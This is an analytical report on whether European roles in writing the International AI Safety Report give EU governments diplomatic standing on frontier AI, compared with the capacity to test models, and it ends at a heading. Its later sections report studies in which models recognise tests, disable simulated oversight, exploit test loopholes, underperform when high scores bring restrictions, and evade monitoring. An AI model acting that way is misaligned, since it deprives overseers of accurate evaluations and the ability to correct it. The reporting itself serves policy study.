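# Scientific assessment reports as a source of European authority on frontier AI risk

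## Scientific assessment, testing and diplomatic standing: the basic ideas

European researchers hold leading roles in writing the International AI Safety Report, the main international review of research on the risks of advanced AI. But when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, most European authorities could not test the model and had "almost no visibility" into it, according to The Decoder's article *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Anthropic thought the model could pose unprecedented cybersecurity risks.

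The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment report, in which appointed experts review existing research for governments without doing new experiments. Governments have relied on such reports for decades, most heavily on the environment. In *Preserving the Epistemic Authority of Science in World Politics* (2018), the political scientist Peter Haas cites a count of 140 global environmental assessments since 1977 and more than 32 international science advisory panels. AI assessments are more recent, and a United Nations scientific panel on AI presented its first report only in July 2026. It is an open question whether European governments gain influence with other governments and AI companies by helping to write agreed science, or whether that influence goes to whoever can test the models.

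### Assessing evidence and producing it

Testing a model means running it and recording what happens, which produces information that did not exist before. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), directed Mythos Preview to attack a simulated corporate network. The model completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

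Someone writing an assessment report starts with AISI's published result and considers how strong a conclusion it supports. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the attempts were independent, three successes are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to about 65 per cent. The writer also checks how closely the simulated network resembles a real one with people defending it, compares the result with other studies, and writes a sentence telling ministers how confident they should be that AI can carry out such attacks. This work produces no new measurement, but it does produce a judgement that a minister could not have reached alone, and that a minister in another country may accept more readily than a claim from AISI or Anthropic.

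Testing requires far more resources than scientific assessment. Measuring what a model can do takes staff, computing power, methods and model access, and this capacity takes years to build. AISI has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023. It began by questioning models in chat, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges (hacking puzzles with a hidden target) and later to multi-step simulated attacks, because the earlier tests kept becoming too easy for the models. Assessment requires people who can read the literature and whom governments trust to weigh it. A country without a frontier developer or a large computing cluster can supply such people, which is much of the reason assessment appeals to Europe.

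Assessment reports depend on what others choose to publish, and they take time to produce. AISI published its Mythos results within six days of the announcement, as Tech Policy Press noted in *How the EU and UK can learn from Anthropic's Mythos*. No panel that has to draft, circulate and revise a text can work that fast. In their own report, summarised by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the members of the UN panel acknowledged that policymakers need scientific evidence but may miss their chance to act if they wait for it to become conclusive. Of the forms of testing, pre-release testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its developer makes it available, does the most to address this problem because the findings can still affect the release.

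### The bodies involved

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws and oversees their enforcement. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Tanner and colleagues report that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to evaluate models before deployment, following earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy democracies, gathers evidence and drafts standards for its members. It also runs the questionnaire in which organisations describe how they manage AI risks. The questionnaire is part of the Hiroshima process, an initiative of the G7, where the leaders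 of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US meet with the EU.

For this question, "Europe" means the EU's institutions and member states. Switzerland, the UK and other non-members count separately. This choice matters for the UK because its AISI had tested Mythos Preview and published its findings while most authorities inside the EU were still waiting to examine the model properly. Including the UK would make Europe a testing power in April 2026 and so answer the question by definition. The UK also left the EU in 2020, is outside the AI Act and arranges its own access with American companies.

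Britain is an awkward comparison, though, because it has a central place in assessment as well as testing. AISI houses the Secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, the staff who organise its work. When another government contacts the UK about a dangerous model, an observer cannot easily tell whether it does so because of the UK's testing or its role in assessment.

### Why governments defer to experts

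A person or body has epistemic authority when others accept its statements of fact without checking them. In international dealings on AI, a government or institution has diplomatic standing when it is consulted, given access and able to change agreed texts. Epistemic authority belongs to authors and panels, and does not necessarily pass to the authors' home countries.

*Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening essay of a journal issue on what he called epistemic communities, gives the best-known account of how experts come to influence states. These communities are networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Their members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a practical purpose. Their influence starts when ministers facing an unfamiliar technical problem are uncertain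 where their country's interest lies and ask specialists. In accepting the answer, the ministers also adopt the specialists' understanding of the problem. Other states then adjust to what the first ones do. The issue's contributors traced such networks in nuclear arms control, whaling and the protection of the ozone layer.

Haas qualified the claim, writing that how far states act on a network's preferences depends strongly on the distribution of power between them. He also observed that leaders often need a crisis before they ask for help, and that when experts split into camps, politics tends to settle the matter. The last point is a difficulty for AI because researchers on AI risk share many methods but disagree, sometimes sharply, about how likely the worst outcomes are. They therefore meet Haas's definition only in part.

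A panel that governments set up differs somewhat from a network of specialists, and Michael Zürn's work fits it better. In *A Theory of Global Governance* (2018), Zürn, a political scientist in Berlin, examined international bodies to which states give authority even though the states are far stronger. His chapter *Reflexive Authorities* distinguishes political authority from epistemic authority, which is held by bodies whose word states accept on matters of knowledge. Such bodies make requests rather than demands. *On the role of contestations, the power of reflexive authority* (Zürn 2020) explains that they depend on recognition even more than churches or state institutions do, because they have no superior resources to fall back on and states keep questioning their requests. Their authority is also limited to a particular function. In Zürn's example, a fitness instructor has authority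 over the head of a large company only on exercise. By the same reasoning, even if every government accepts a panel's account of AI risk, the panel has no say over which governments may examine a model.

In *Global governance in the age of epistemic authority* (2020), Vincent Pouliot, a political scientist at McGill University, doubted that states defer to international organisations because the organisations "know better". He argued that politics often overrides rational argument and that epistemic authority is fluid and easily contested. Zürn answered that states dispute particular requests but hardly challenge the shared body of knowledge beneath them. If Pouliot is right, a government's endorsement of an AI assessment report is weak evidence of deference, because a government gives up very little by endorsing a document that obliges nobody to do anything. It would be better evidence if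 a government accepted a finding that it had reason to dislike.

In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), Cash, Clark and colleagues examined what a panel has to do to earn deference. They concluded that scientific information is more likely to lead to action when its producers raise its salience, credibility and legitimacy together. *From regional climate models to usable information*, a later article on climate science, defines these terms. Information is salient if it bears on the decision at hand, credible if it meets scientific standards, and legitimate if its producers were unbiased and took account of the interests of the people concerned.

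AISI's three-in-ten result is salient and, for anyone who trusts the institute's methods, credible. Its legitimacy is less secure abroad. A government in Paris or Brasília might reasonably hesitate to rely on a figure that one country's officials obtained through an arrangement with one American company. The UN panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, so it is hard to accuse of serving a single country, but it is slow. This is a reason to expect assessment and testing to be more useful together than apart, although Cash and colleagues were writing about sustainable development and did not consider this case.

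The qualities that earn deference can also conflict. Haas pointed out in 2018 that a wide geographical spread of members may be hard to combine with specialised competence, and that candour about disagreement can weaken a panel's reputation for knowledge. By his criteria, states judge experts' impartiality partly by their independence from the governments that sponsor them. A European government that presents a report as its own diplomatic achievement therefore weakens the authority that made the report valuable.

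### Five signs of standing

Nobody can measure diplomatic standing directly, but it leaves traces:

1. A seat where governments or companies negotiate.
2. Influence on agreed text, so that wording a government proposed survives into the final version.
3. Access to models, above all before release.
4. Use of a government's findings, or its experts' findings, in other countries' rules.
5. Being consulted in a crisis.

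A seat at a meeting can be nearly worthless as evidence of diplomatic standing, since all 193 UN member states had one at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Influence on the text is stronger evidence but is hard to establish, because negotiators seldom publish their drafts. A speech calling for a principle shows what a delegation wanted, but showing that the delegation influenced the text requires an earlier draft without those words, or a participant's account of one.

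Access to models is easier to observe, provided one notes the date and the terms. The EU's cybersecurity agency obtained a later Anthropic model, Mythos 5, in September 2026 after Brussels negotiated for it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). This access would have meant much more five months earlier. A government can also lose access. Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1 that month, and in October the British AI minister promised that such testing would continue, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

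The use of findings in foreign rules is the sign on which assessment should do best, since lawmakers can borrow from a public document without asking anyone. For example, the incident-reporting provisions of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, draw partly on the International AI Safety Report, according to Tanner and colleagues' published summary of an expert meeting. This plainly reflects well on the report, but it is much less clear how much credit any European government receives, since California legislators can use the report without knowing where its authors live.

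Being consulted in a crisis is the most demanding sign of diplomatic standing. In ordinary times, officials invite people out of courtesy or habit, or to keep a coalition together. When they have only a few days to decide, they call people who have something they need. Haas's argument about shocks suggests that experts are most in demand at such moments, but it does not settle whether officials will turn to those who can summarise the literature or those who have recently tested the model.

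### Three hypotheses

Three hypotheses give different predictions about how others will treat a government with a strong role in assessment and little testing capacity. This is roughly the position of most EU member states in April 2026.

The substitution hypothesis is that scientific assessment can substitute for testing as a source of diplomatic standing. Governments whose experts shape the agreed science would be consulted, see their wording adopted and eventually gain access to models, even if they cannot run evaluations themselves. Haas's 1992 account offers some support, because in it influence comes from defining the problem for people who do not yet understand it.

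If assessment and testing are complements, each would make the other more valuable. A government that only takes part in assessment would then have some standing, but noticeably less than one that also tests. A test result would have more influence once an international panel had examined it, and a panel with experienced testers among its authors would spot a weak experiment sooner. The argument of Cash and colleagues lends some support to this view.

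The dependence hypothesis holds that assessment earns standing only when backed by testing, either because other governments listen mainly to those with first-hand results or because a report can contain only what testers and developers decide to release. If this is right, a government that assesses without testing would be welcomed at conferences but ignored in an emergency. One that does test would lose little by staying out of assessment altogether.

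Complementarity and dependence both predict that countries with strong testing will do better, so they are easy to confuse. They differ in what they predict for governments that assess but cannot test. If those governments are consulted when something goes wrong, or change a text that others cared about, that is evidence against dependence. The comparison works best where one capacity changes and the other does not, as when an authority gains access to a model but its part in the reports stays the same.

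All three hypotheses may also be wrong, because standing on AI may come from more ordinary kinds of power. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for everyone else. Access to a model may depend only on where its developer is based and what that developer's government permits. The EU has a large market and legal powers over companies that sell into it. Either could lead others to listen to the EU, and its scientists would then appear to be the reason. Cases in which access changed after a decision in Washington, while European science and testing stayed the same, would count against all three hypotheses.

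## Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Researchers at EU-based institutions held four of the nine senior writing posts on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, but no EU institution had a comparable role in running it. The British government commissioned the report and owns the copyright, staff in Britain and Canada organised the work, and a professor in Montreal decided the final wording.

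### From Bletchley Park to the second edition

The report originated at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Thirty nations at the summit agreed to develop an independent international report on frontier AI, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). As host, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing.

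Each version so far has come out shortly before an AI summit. An interim report appeared in May 2024, before the Seoul summit. It had 75 contributors, according to Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues in *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second on 3 February 2026, before the summit in India. By then the organisers counted more than 100 experts. The team also published two shorter Key Updates, in October and November 2025.

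Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, names the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the inspiration for the report in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). Governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, but they do not approve the text of the AI report.

Under the report's rules, the Chair picks the writers, and governments nominate only the members of the Expert Advisory Panel. Early publicity overstated the governments' role in writing it. In a UK government press release on the first advisory panel, Bengio said the Bletchley countries "will all have a hand in its writing". Mila later described all 96 experts behind the January 2025 edition as nominees of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

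### How the team produces an edition

The rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures. They formally covered only the interim version and the first full edition, and the UK intended to review them before any further report. The 2026 edition gives a shorter account of much the same process.

The UK commissioned the report, and the Chair then had authority over its scope, writers and content, including the final wording. The Secretariat handles recruitment and advises the Chair on whom to appoint. The 2026 edition had two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a further Writing Group of 24. The writers make no policy recommendations. Under the rules, they may cite work that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for it, but they must say where experts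 disagree and why.

The report goes through two rounds of review. Specialists outside the team first read early drafts on their own subjects. The writers then combine these into a single draft and send it to the Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior advisers appointed by the Chair, and to companies and civil society organisations. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list includes the Italian company Domyn but not Mistral, the French company that is the EU's best-known model developer.

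Some of this review is only partly external. Five of the civil society organisations that reviewed the report also employ people who wrote or advised on it: the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and colleagues can be harsh critics, but it gives these organisations more than one way to influence the text.

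Governments contribute to the report through the panel. Their nominees read drafts, send comments and meet at least twice for each edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe this role as "technical feedback only" and add that the panel does not endorse any policy or regulatory approach. The nominees cannot choose the writers, vote on the text or block a sentence.

The EU's nominee is Juha Heikkilä. The July 2025 panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice describes him as Adviser for Artificial Intelligence at the European AI Office. Under the 2024 rules, if Heikkilä thought a draft passage on cyberattacks overstated the evidence, the Secretariat would collate his comment with those of other nominees and coordinate any edits. If another nominee thought the passage was too weak, Bengio and the Secretariat would look for wording that both could accept.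 If they found none, Bengio would decide. Heikkilä would then see a near-final version and could ask for a footnote or an appendix recording the disagreement.

This power is real but modest. A nominee with a good argument can change the text, as any reviewer can, and a footnote recording the EU representative's disagreement would embarrass the Chair. Governments usually get wording into agreed texts by trading their support for concessions elsewhere. A nominee cannot do this, because the Chair can publish without any government's consent.

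Government nominees and companies commented on the draft of the 2025 edition, and the writers considered their comments. The UK government's statement on its page for that edition that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" therefore cannot be literally true. The rules let the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, reject comments, but the nominees' comments are not public, so readers cannot tell how often he did.

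The report is also meant to influence the countries represented on its panel, and the July 2025 notice asks members to share and promote the findings at home. Heikkilä can take them directly to the AI Office. An official who has read successive drafts and heard other governments' objections knows more about the state of the evidence than one who reads only the final document. This knowledge may well be worth more to the EU than the chance to amend a paragraph, but it does not require anyone abroad to defer to Brussels.

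### Counting the 2026 contributors

Bengio and colleagues list each contributor's employer but not their nationality. The table below counts each writer and senior adviser under the country where their employer is mainly based. Panel nominees count towards whoever nominated them, so the EU figure includes both the EU's own nominee and those of its member states. The last column includes two writers who list themselves as independent and two people at organisations without an obvious national base, Telic Research and the AI Collaborative. The table excludes the Chair and the two advisers who helped Bengio plan the edition.

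| Group | Total | EU | UK | US | Other or unplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead writers, chapter leads and core writers | 9 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Writing Group | 24 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Whole writing team | 33 | 5 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Senior advisers | 24 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 24 |

EU-based writers hold four of the nine senior posts (44 per cent) but make up 15 per cent of the whole writing team. The four are Carina Prunkl, a lead writer at the French national computing institute Inria; Maksym Andriushchenko, a chapter lead at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen; Malcolm Murray, a chapter lead at SaferAI in Paris; and Philip Fox, a core writer at the KIRA Center in Berlin. Lucia Velasco of Maastricht University is the only EU-based member of the larger Writing Group.

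Which of the two percentages better reflects influence on the text depends on how the team divided the work, and the report does not credit individual passages. Lead writers and chapter leads presumably have more say than others over what a chapter covers and how it treats conflicting studies, which would make the 44 per cent the better measure. However, it is based on only nine people, so reclassifying one of them would change it by 11 percentage points.

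SaferAI and the KIRA Center are small non-profit organisations, and such organisations also account for much of the British total. If only academic institutions and public agencies count, the EU has three of the 33 writers, the UK five and the US nine, and the EU's share of the nine senior posts falls to two. The British figure drops by more than half because Oxford and London have an unusual concentration of small AI policy organisations, many of which did not exist ten years ago. EU governments could encourage a similar concentration fairly cheaply, at least compared with building a testing institute.

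A cruder count would flatter the EU. The paper listing for Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has 92 authors, and 17 of them have an EU employer or an EU nominator, against 16 for the UK. But the 92 include all 32 panel nominees, whose role was to comment. (Even the list of names is not quite stable. The report's recommended citation includes a further senior adviser, the American computer scientist Edward Felten, who does not appear on the contributors' page.)

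Counting by nationality would give different totals, though nobody outside the project can do the full count. Among the senior advisers, Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, counts towards the US because she works at Stanford. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto are both British-born. Reclassifying these three would change the split from ten American, four EU and four British advisers to eight, five and six. The Chair, Bengio, would be hard to classify because he was born in Paris and has made his career in Canada. In the writing team, the European share could rise or fall, because European institutes hire from all over the world and American universities employ many Europeans.

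Employer is a better measure of diplomatic standing than nationality. An institute in Tübingen or Paris keeps its expertise when a project ends, and a government can call on it, fund it or lose it. A Dutch citizen at Stanford may have excellent contacts in Brussels, but the Netherlands has no particular claim on their work. Even the employer count measures the supply of experts, not the influence of governments. The Chair appointed Prunkl, and although Inria is a public institute, the rules give the French government no say in what she writes.

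Of the groups behind the report, the panel most closely reflects government representation. France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain each nominated one member, and the EU nominated another, giving the EU side seven of the 32 places. Switzerland, Ukraine and the UK had one each. The remaining 21 EU member states had no nominee of their own. The panel draws on the countries that the UK invited to Bletchley Park in 2023, so its makeup reflects that guest list more than any judgement about expertise.

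The nominees have different professional backgrounds. Antonio Krüger, for Germany, runs the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Nuria Oliver, for Spain, directs the research institute ELLIS Alicante. Italy chose Andrea Monti, a legal expert for a government undersecretary. Two of the seven nominees were replaced late in the process. The July 2025 list included Guillaume Avrin, the French government's coordinator for AI, and Ciarán Seoighe of Research Ireland, but neither is among the authors in February 2026. The July list also included an American nominee, a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) still counted 30 countries that November in the second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report*. The final edition has 29, without the United States.

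### Who runs the process

The 2026 Secretariat has 14 named members: nine at AISI in the UK, five at Mila in Montreal, and none at an EU institution. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair, mentions only the UK part of the Secretariat, but the report itself lists both.

These jobs carry more influence than their administrative title suggests. Under the 2024 rules, the Secretariat advises the Chair on who should be in the writing group, sets up and convenes the panel, and advises on making the text suitable for a policy audience. Someone who merges the comments of 32 nominees into a working document has to decide which comments make the same point and which need the Chair's attention. There is no public evidence that British officials have used this position to steer the text, and the Chair could overrule them if they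 tried. But they see every government's comments, which is a considerable advantage for a country that wants to know what others think about AI risk.

Crown copyright matters less. The British state owns the text, and the report carries a serial number from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the Open Government Licence allows anyone to reuse the material with acknowledgement. Ownership therefore gives the UK recognition but no veto over how others use the findings. The forewords also give recognition. Bengio wrote one, the British AI minister wrote another, and the Indian minister whose government was about to host the summit wrote the third, so readers who stop there will associate the report with Canada, Britain and India.

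The UK has said it will provide the Secretariat only until governments agree on a suitable long-term international home. An EU member state or an EU institution could in principle offer one. Hosting the Secretariat would give Europe a role in running the report, which it does not have now, and would cost much less than acquiring the capacity to test frontier models. But several governments already see the EU mainly as a regulator of AI companies, and they might see a report produced in Brussels as an argument for the AI Act. A host such as the OECD, or a country with no AI law of comparable reach, would not have this problem.

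The question of a permanent organisation has also come up for the summits. In July 2026, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues) found that the series still depended on informal arrangements and an ad hoc secretariat, and called for something more durable. Its first author, Lucia Velasco, also worked on the International AI Safety Report, and its co-authors include Bengio and two of Mila's five Secretariat members, Jonathan Barry and Benjamin Prud'homme. The published summary does not propose a new host for the International AI Safety Report.

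### The narrower scope of 2026

The January 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition leaves these out and concentrates on what Bengio and colleagues call "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. These include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and effects on jobs and human autonomy. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues had already criticised the original report in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* for its narrow scope and limited set of stakeholders. Their criticism of its scope applies more strongly to the 2026 edition.

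In the foreword, Bengio gives two reasons for the narrower focus on frontier risks. These risks are highly uncertain, so careful analysis can be especially valuable, and a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the UN scientific panel. The second reason has some force, particularly since Tanner and colleagues report that Bengio now co-chairs the UN panel. But the panel did not present its first report until July 2026, so for five months neither body had a current assessment of the older subjects.

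The team also appeals to the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 summit. In it, governments stressed that particular safety risks arise at the frontier, which supports the narrower focus, but they also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The mandate would therefore have allowed the wider scope too, and it was up to the Chair to choose between them.

European officials could have had good reasons to oppose or support the omissions, or could have disagreed among themselves. The EU has major laws in three of the four omitted areas, covering data protection, copyright and, through the AI Act, discriminatory uses of AI. An assessment that treated these subjects as central risks would have given those laws scientific support in countries that consider them excessive, so the EU may have had reason to resist leaving them out. But the AI Office also has to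 supervise the most capable general-purpose models, and a detailed review of cyber, biological and control risks is more useful for that task than another chapter on bias.

The public record does not show whether the change of scope reflects European influence, so the change is not evidence either way. Bengio writes that the decision followed "extensive consultation" but does not say who took part, and neither the foreword nor the footnote on scope attributes a view to any government. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, an EU-based organisation, was probably close to the decision, as he was one of two advisers to the Chair during the planning phase, from February to July 2025. His advice is not public either. The panel's comments, an earlier outline or a participant's account could help settle the question.

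In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" means risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues instead use the term for risks that come from how AI changes human behaviour, organisations and society, rather than directly from what a model can do, and they warn readers of the difference in their glossary. A finding about AI-assisted bioweapons can therefore concern a systemic risk for the AI Office but falls under "malicious use" in the report.

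The difference between the report's definition and the one in EU law could matter when governments start to borrow the report's language, because they will pick up the report's meaning. It suggests that the EU's legal vocabulary did not become the common one, even though an AI Office adviser was on the panel. That does not necessarily mean the EU was defeated, since nobody outside the process knows whether it asked for its own definition, and the warning in the glossary may have come from a European comment.

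### A third edition

There is little news of a third edition. BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, announced in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that the next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The announcement does not mention a new report, and neither does the summary that Velasco and colleagues published a month earlier. The UK's public commitment to Bengio as Chair covered 2025, but he stayed on to complete the February 2026 edition.

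If the organisers keep to the pattern of the first three versions, they will publish the next one in the first half of 2027. Work on the second edition started a year before publication, and planning took almost half of that time. If they follow the same schedule and publish just before the Geneva summit, planning would start in about June 2026 and drafting towards the end of that year.

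## What evidence the International AI Safety Report rests on

Most of the evidence behind the 2026 report's main findings on dangerous AI capabilities comes from the United States, and nearly half comes from AI companies, which mostly tested or monitored their own models. Fifteen of those findings rest on 32 documents. American organisations produced 25 of the documents and an EU institution produced one, although EU-based writers held four of the nine senior writing posts.

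### Tracing fifteen findings

The fifteen findings come from three chapters, five from each:

- **Cyberattacks:** State-linked groups use AI in their operations. In a contest, AI found most of the flaws that the organisers had planted in software. An attacker automated most of an intrusion. AI agents still fail at long attacks. Scores on standard hacking tests have risen.
- **Biological and chemical risks:** A model beat most experts at solving problems in virology experiments. Models match experts on several other tests. Developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices build weapons. Studies of how much AI helps novices disagree. Few AI tools for biological design have safeguards.
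- **Loss of control** (AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no affordable way to regain it): Models can tell when someone is testing them. They have disabled simulated oversight in laboratories. They exploit loopholes in tests. They can work alone for longer. They cannot yet reliably copy themselves to new computers.

The count covers every document that Bengio and colleagues cite at the point in the chapter where they set out each finding. Each document counts towards its publisher or, for academic papers, the lead author's institution, and towards the country where that organisation has its headquarters. Three documents support findings in two chapters, and the last column counts each of them once.

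| | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical | Loss of control | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 7 | 8 | 3 | 15 |
| Government body | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Independent evaluator or institute | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| University or public research institute | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total documents** | **15** | **12** | **8** | **32** |
| United States | 12 | 11 | 5 | 25 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
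| EU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The totals depend on which findings are counted. Including the finding that AI can now support top scientists would add two developer papers and raise the developers' share from 47 to 50 per cent. The report cites only two documents for the contest result, but the count leaves out its broader claim that AI helps to discover software flaws, for which it cites seven. A long system card (the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests) counts the same as a short web post. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so counting its two system cards as British would raise the UK's total to seven. Joint work is also hard to assign to one country. A study by Apollo Research, a London evaluator, and OpenAI counts as Apollo's, and a paper led from Singapore has Austrian co-authors. None of these changes would give the EU more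 than two documents.

The mix of sources differs between subjects for practical reasons. Anyone with ordinary customer access to a model can test it on hacking puzzles or open-source software, so universities and public institutes produced seven of the fifteen documents on cyberattacks. The EU's only document is one of these seven, a paper from TU Wien in Vienna on AI and penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). Biological tests are harder to run openly because studying or publishing how well AI helps with weapons may break security laws or international treaties. Researchers often test how well AI helps with harmless substitute tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Developers supplied eight of the twelve documents on this subject, and universities none.

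EU institutions do appear elsewhere in the references. Bengio and colleagues cite the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, for the point that AI has mainly helped attackers do familiar things faster or at larger scale. They also quote the EU's diplomatic service on foreign influence operations. Both bodies provided useful reports of attackers' activity, but neither measured model capabilities.

The count gives the dependence hypothesis some support. The writers needed someone to run tests and publish the results, but it did not have to be their own governments. A researcher in Tübingen can judge an OpenAI system card as well as one in Boston can, but OpenAI decides what goes into the card.

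### From a hacking contest to the executive summary

One of the report's most quotable figures comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest organised by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In the final, the competitors' AI systems searched real software for vulnerabilities with the help of conventional security tools. The organisers had planted flaws in the software, so they knew how many there were to find. Bengio and colleagues cite DARPA's 2025 announcement of the results and a technical paper in which one team described its system.

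The International AI Safety Report states in the body of the chapter that one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had introduced, along with some that nobody had planted. The summary box at the start of the chapter omits that the organisers had introduced the flaws and gives the figure as 77 per cent of "vulnerabilities in real software". It also places the system in the top 5 per cent of more than 400 mostly human teams, a ranking that does not appear in the body. The executive summary, which is the part ministers are most likely to read, gives the figure as 77 per cent of "the vulnerabilities present in real software".

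The two shorter versions make a much bigger claim. Nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a real program contains, so nobody can calculate what share of them an AI system has found. The percentage makes sense only for planted flaws, which may be easier to find than those that programmers leave by accident. The 77 per cent may also be the finalists' combined result rather than one system's score.

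A careful reader could have caught the change in wording by comparing the executive summary with the chapter, without access to any AI model. The test was sound as far as anyone can tell, and the error was introduced during summarising, which assessments are supposed to do well.

### What the writers had to take on trust

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Unlike the contest, which was unusually open, this claim rests on records Anthropic holds of what the attacker asked and what the models did. The International AI Safety Report's writers could compare Anthropic's account with similar ones from Google and OpenAI, but they could not recalculate the percentage, so the report attributes the claim to "one AI developer" and notes that nobody had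 reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world.

The finding about safeguards against biological weapons depends even more on trust. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released models with extra safeguards in 2025. OpenAI called its decision precautionary and acknowledged that it lacked "definitive evidence" that its models had reached the dangerous level. Anthropic said much the same about Claude Opus 4. The companies made these judgements about their own products, partly from results that outsiders cannot see. Developers report biological tests in varying detail and withhold some results because publishing them could be dangerous. The same companies reviewed the draft and could correct mistakes about their own tests, but no other reviewer had the data to contradict them.

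Outsiders can check some results. SecureBio, an American non-profit, led the work on the virology test, in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. OpenAI had released o3 to the public, so another group could repeat the test if it obtained the questions. AISI tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which were also public, on the steps a model would need to copy itself. The models did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently at the other steps. However, AISI has closer relations with developers than most laboratories do.

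Independent testing matters partly because developers can underestimate their own models. Bengio and colleagues cite work by XBOW, a security company, that reportedly drew stronger hacking performance from a model than its pre-release tests had shown. XBOW used scaffolding, software that helps a model plan and use tools. If Bengio and colleagues had relied only on the developer's figure, they would have repeated an underestimate with the authority of an international panel.

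### Models that recognise tests

Even an honest and detailed result can mislead if a model behaves differently during a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report listed this among the main findings in its press release. In the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the o3 model was given unrealistic tasks and wrote in its reasoning that they might be a test of whether it would falsely mark work as complete. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.

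The problem affects low scores more than high ones. A model that completes a dangerous task is able to do it, whether or not it recognised the test, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or be underperforming. Governments often turn to tests for reassurance that a model cannot do something, and low scores now provide less of that reassurance.

Reviewers normally guard against one bad study by comparing it with others, but this helps little when all the studies share a flaw. Five evaluators might each record a low score because the model recognised their tests and behaved differently. Checking for this means examining the model's written reasoning or internal workings, which usually requires the developer's cooperation for the most advanced models. Researchers have also tried to train the behaviour away. In early results, training reduced it without eliminating it, and penalising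 it can lead models to evade monitoring instead.

The 2025 edition already warned that assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of that edition, finds this unsurprising because technical measures typically are not meant to address the context in which people use a system. If the critique is right, better tests of models would still leave part of the risk unmeasured. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Europe is better placed to produce this kind of evidence than to test unreleased models, because studies of real use require cooperation from hospitals and firms that use AI, not from the companies that build it.

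### The evidence dilemma and the time lag

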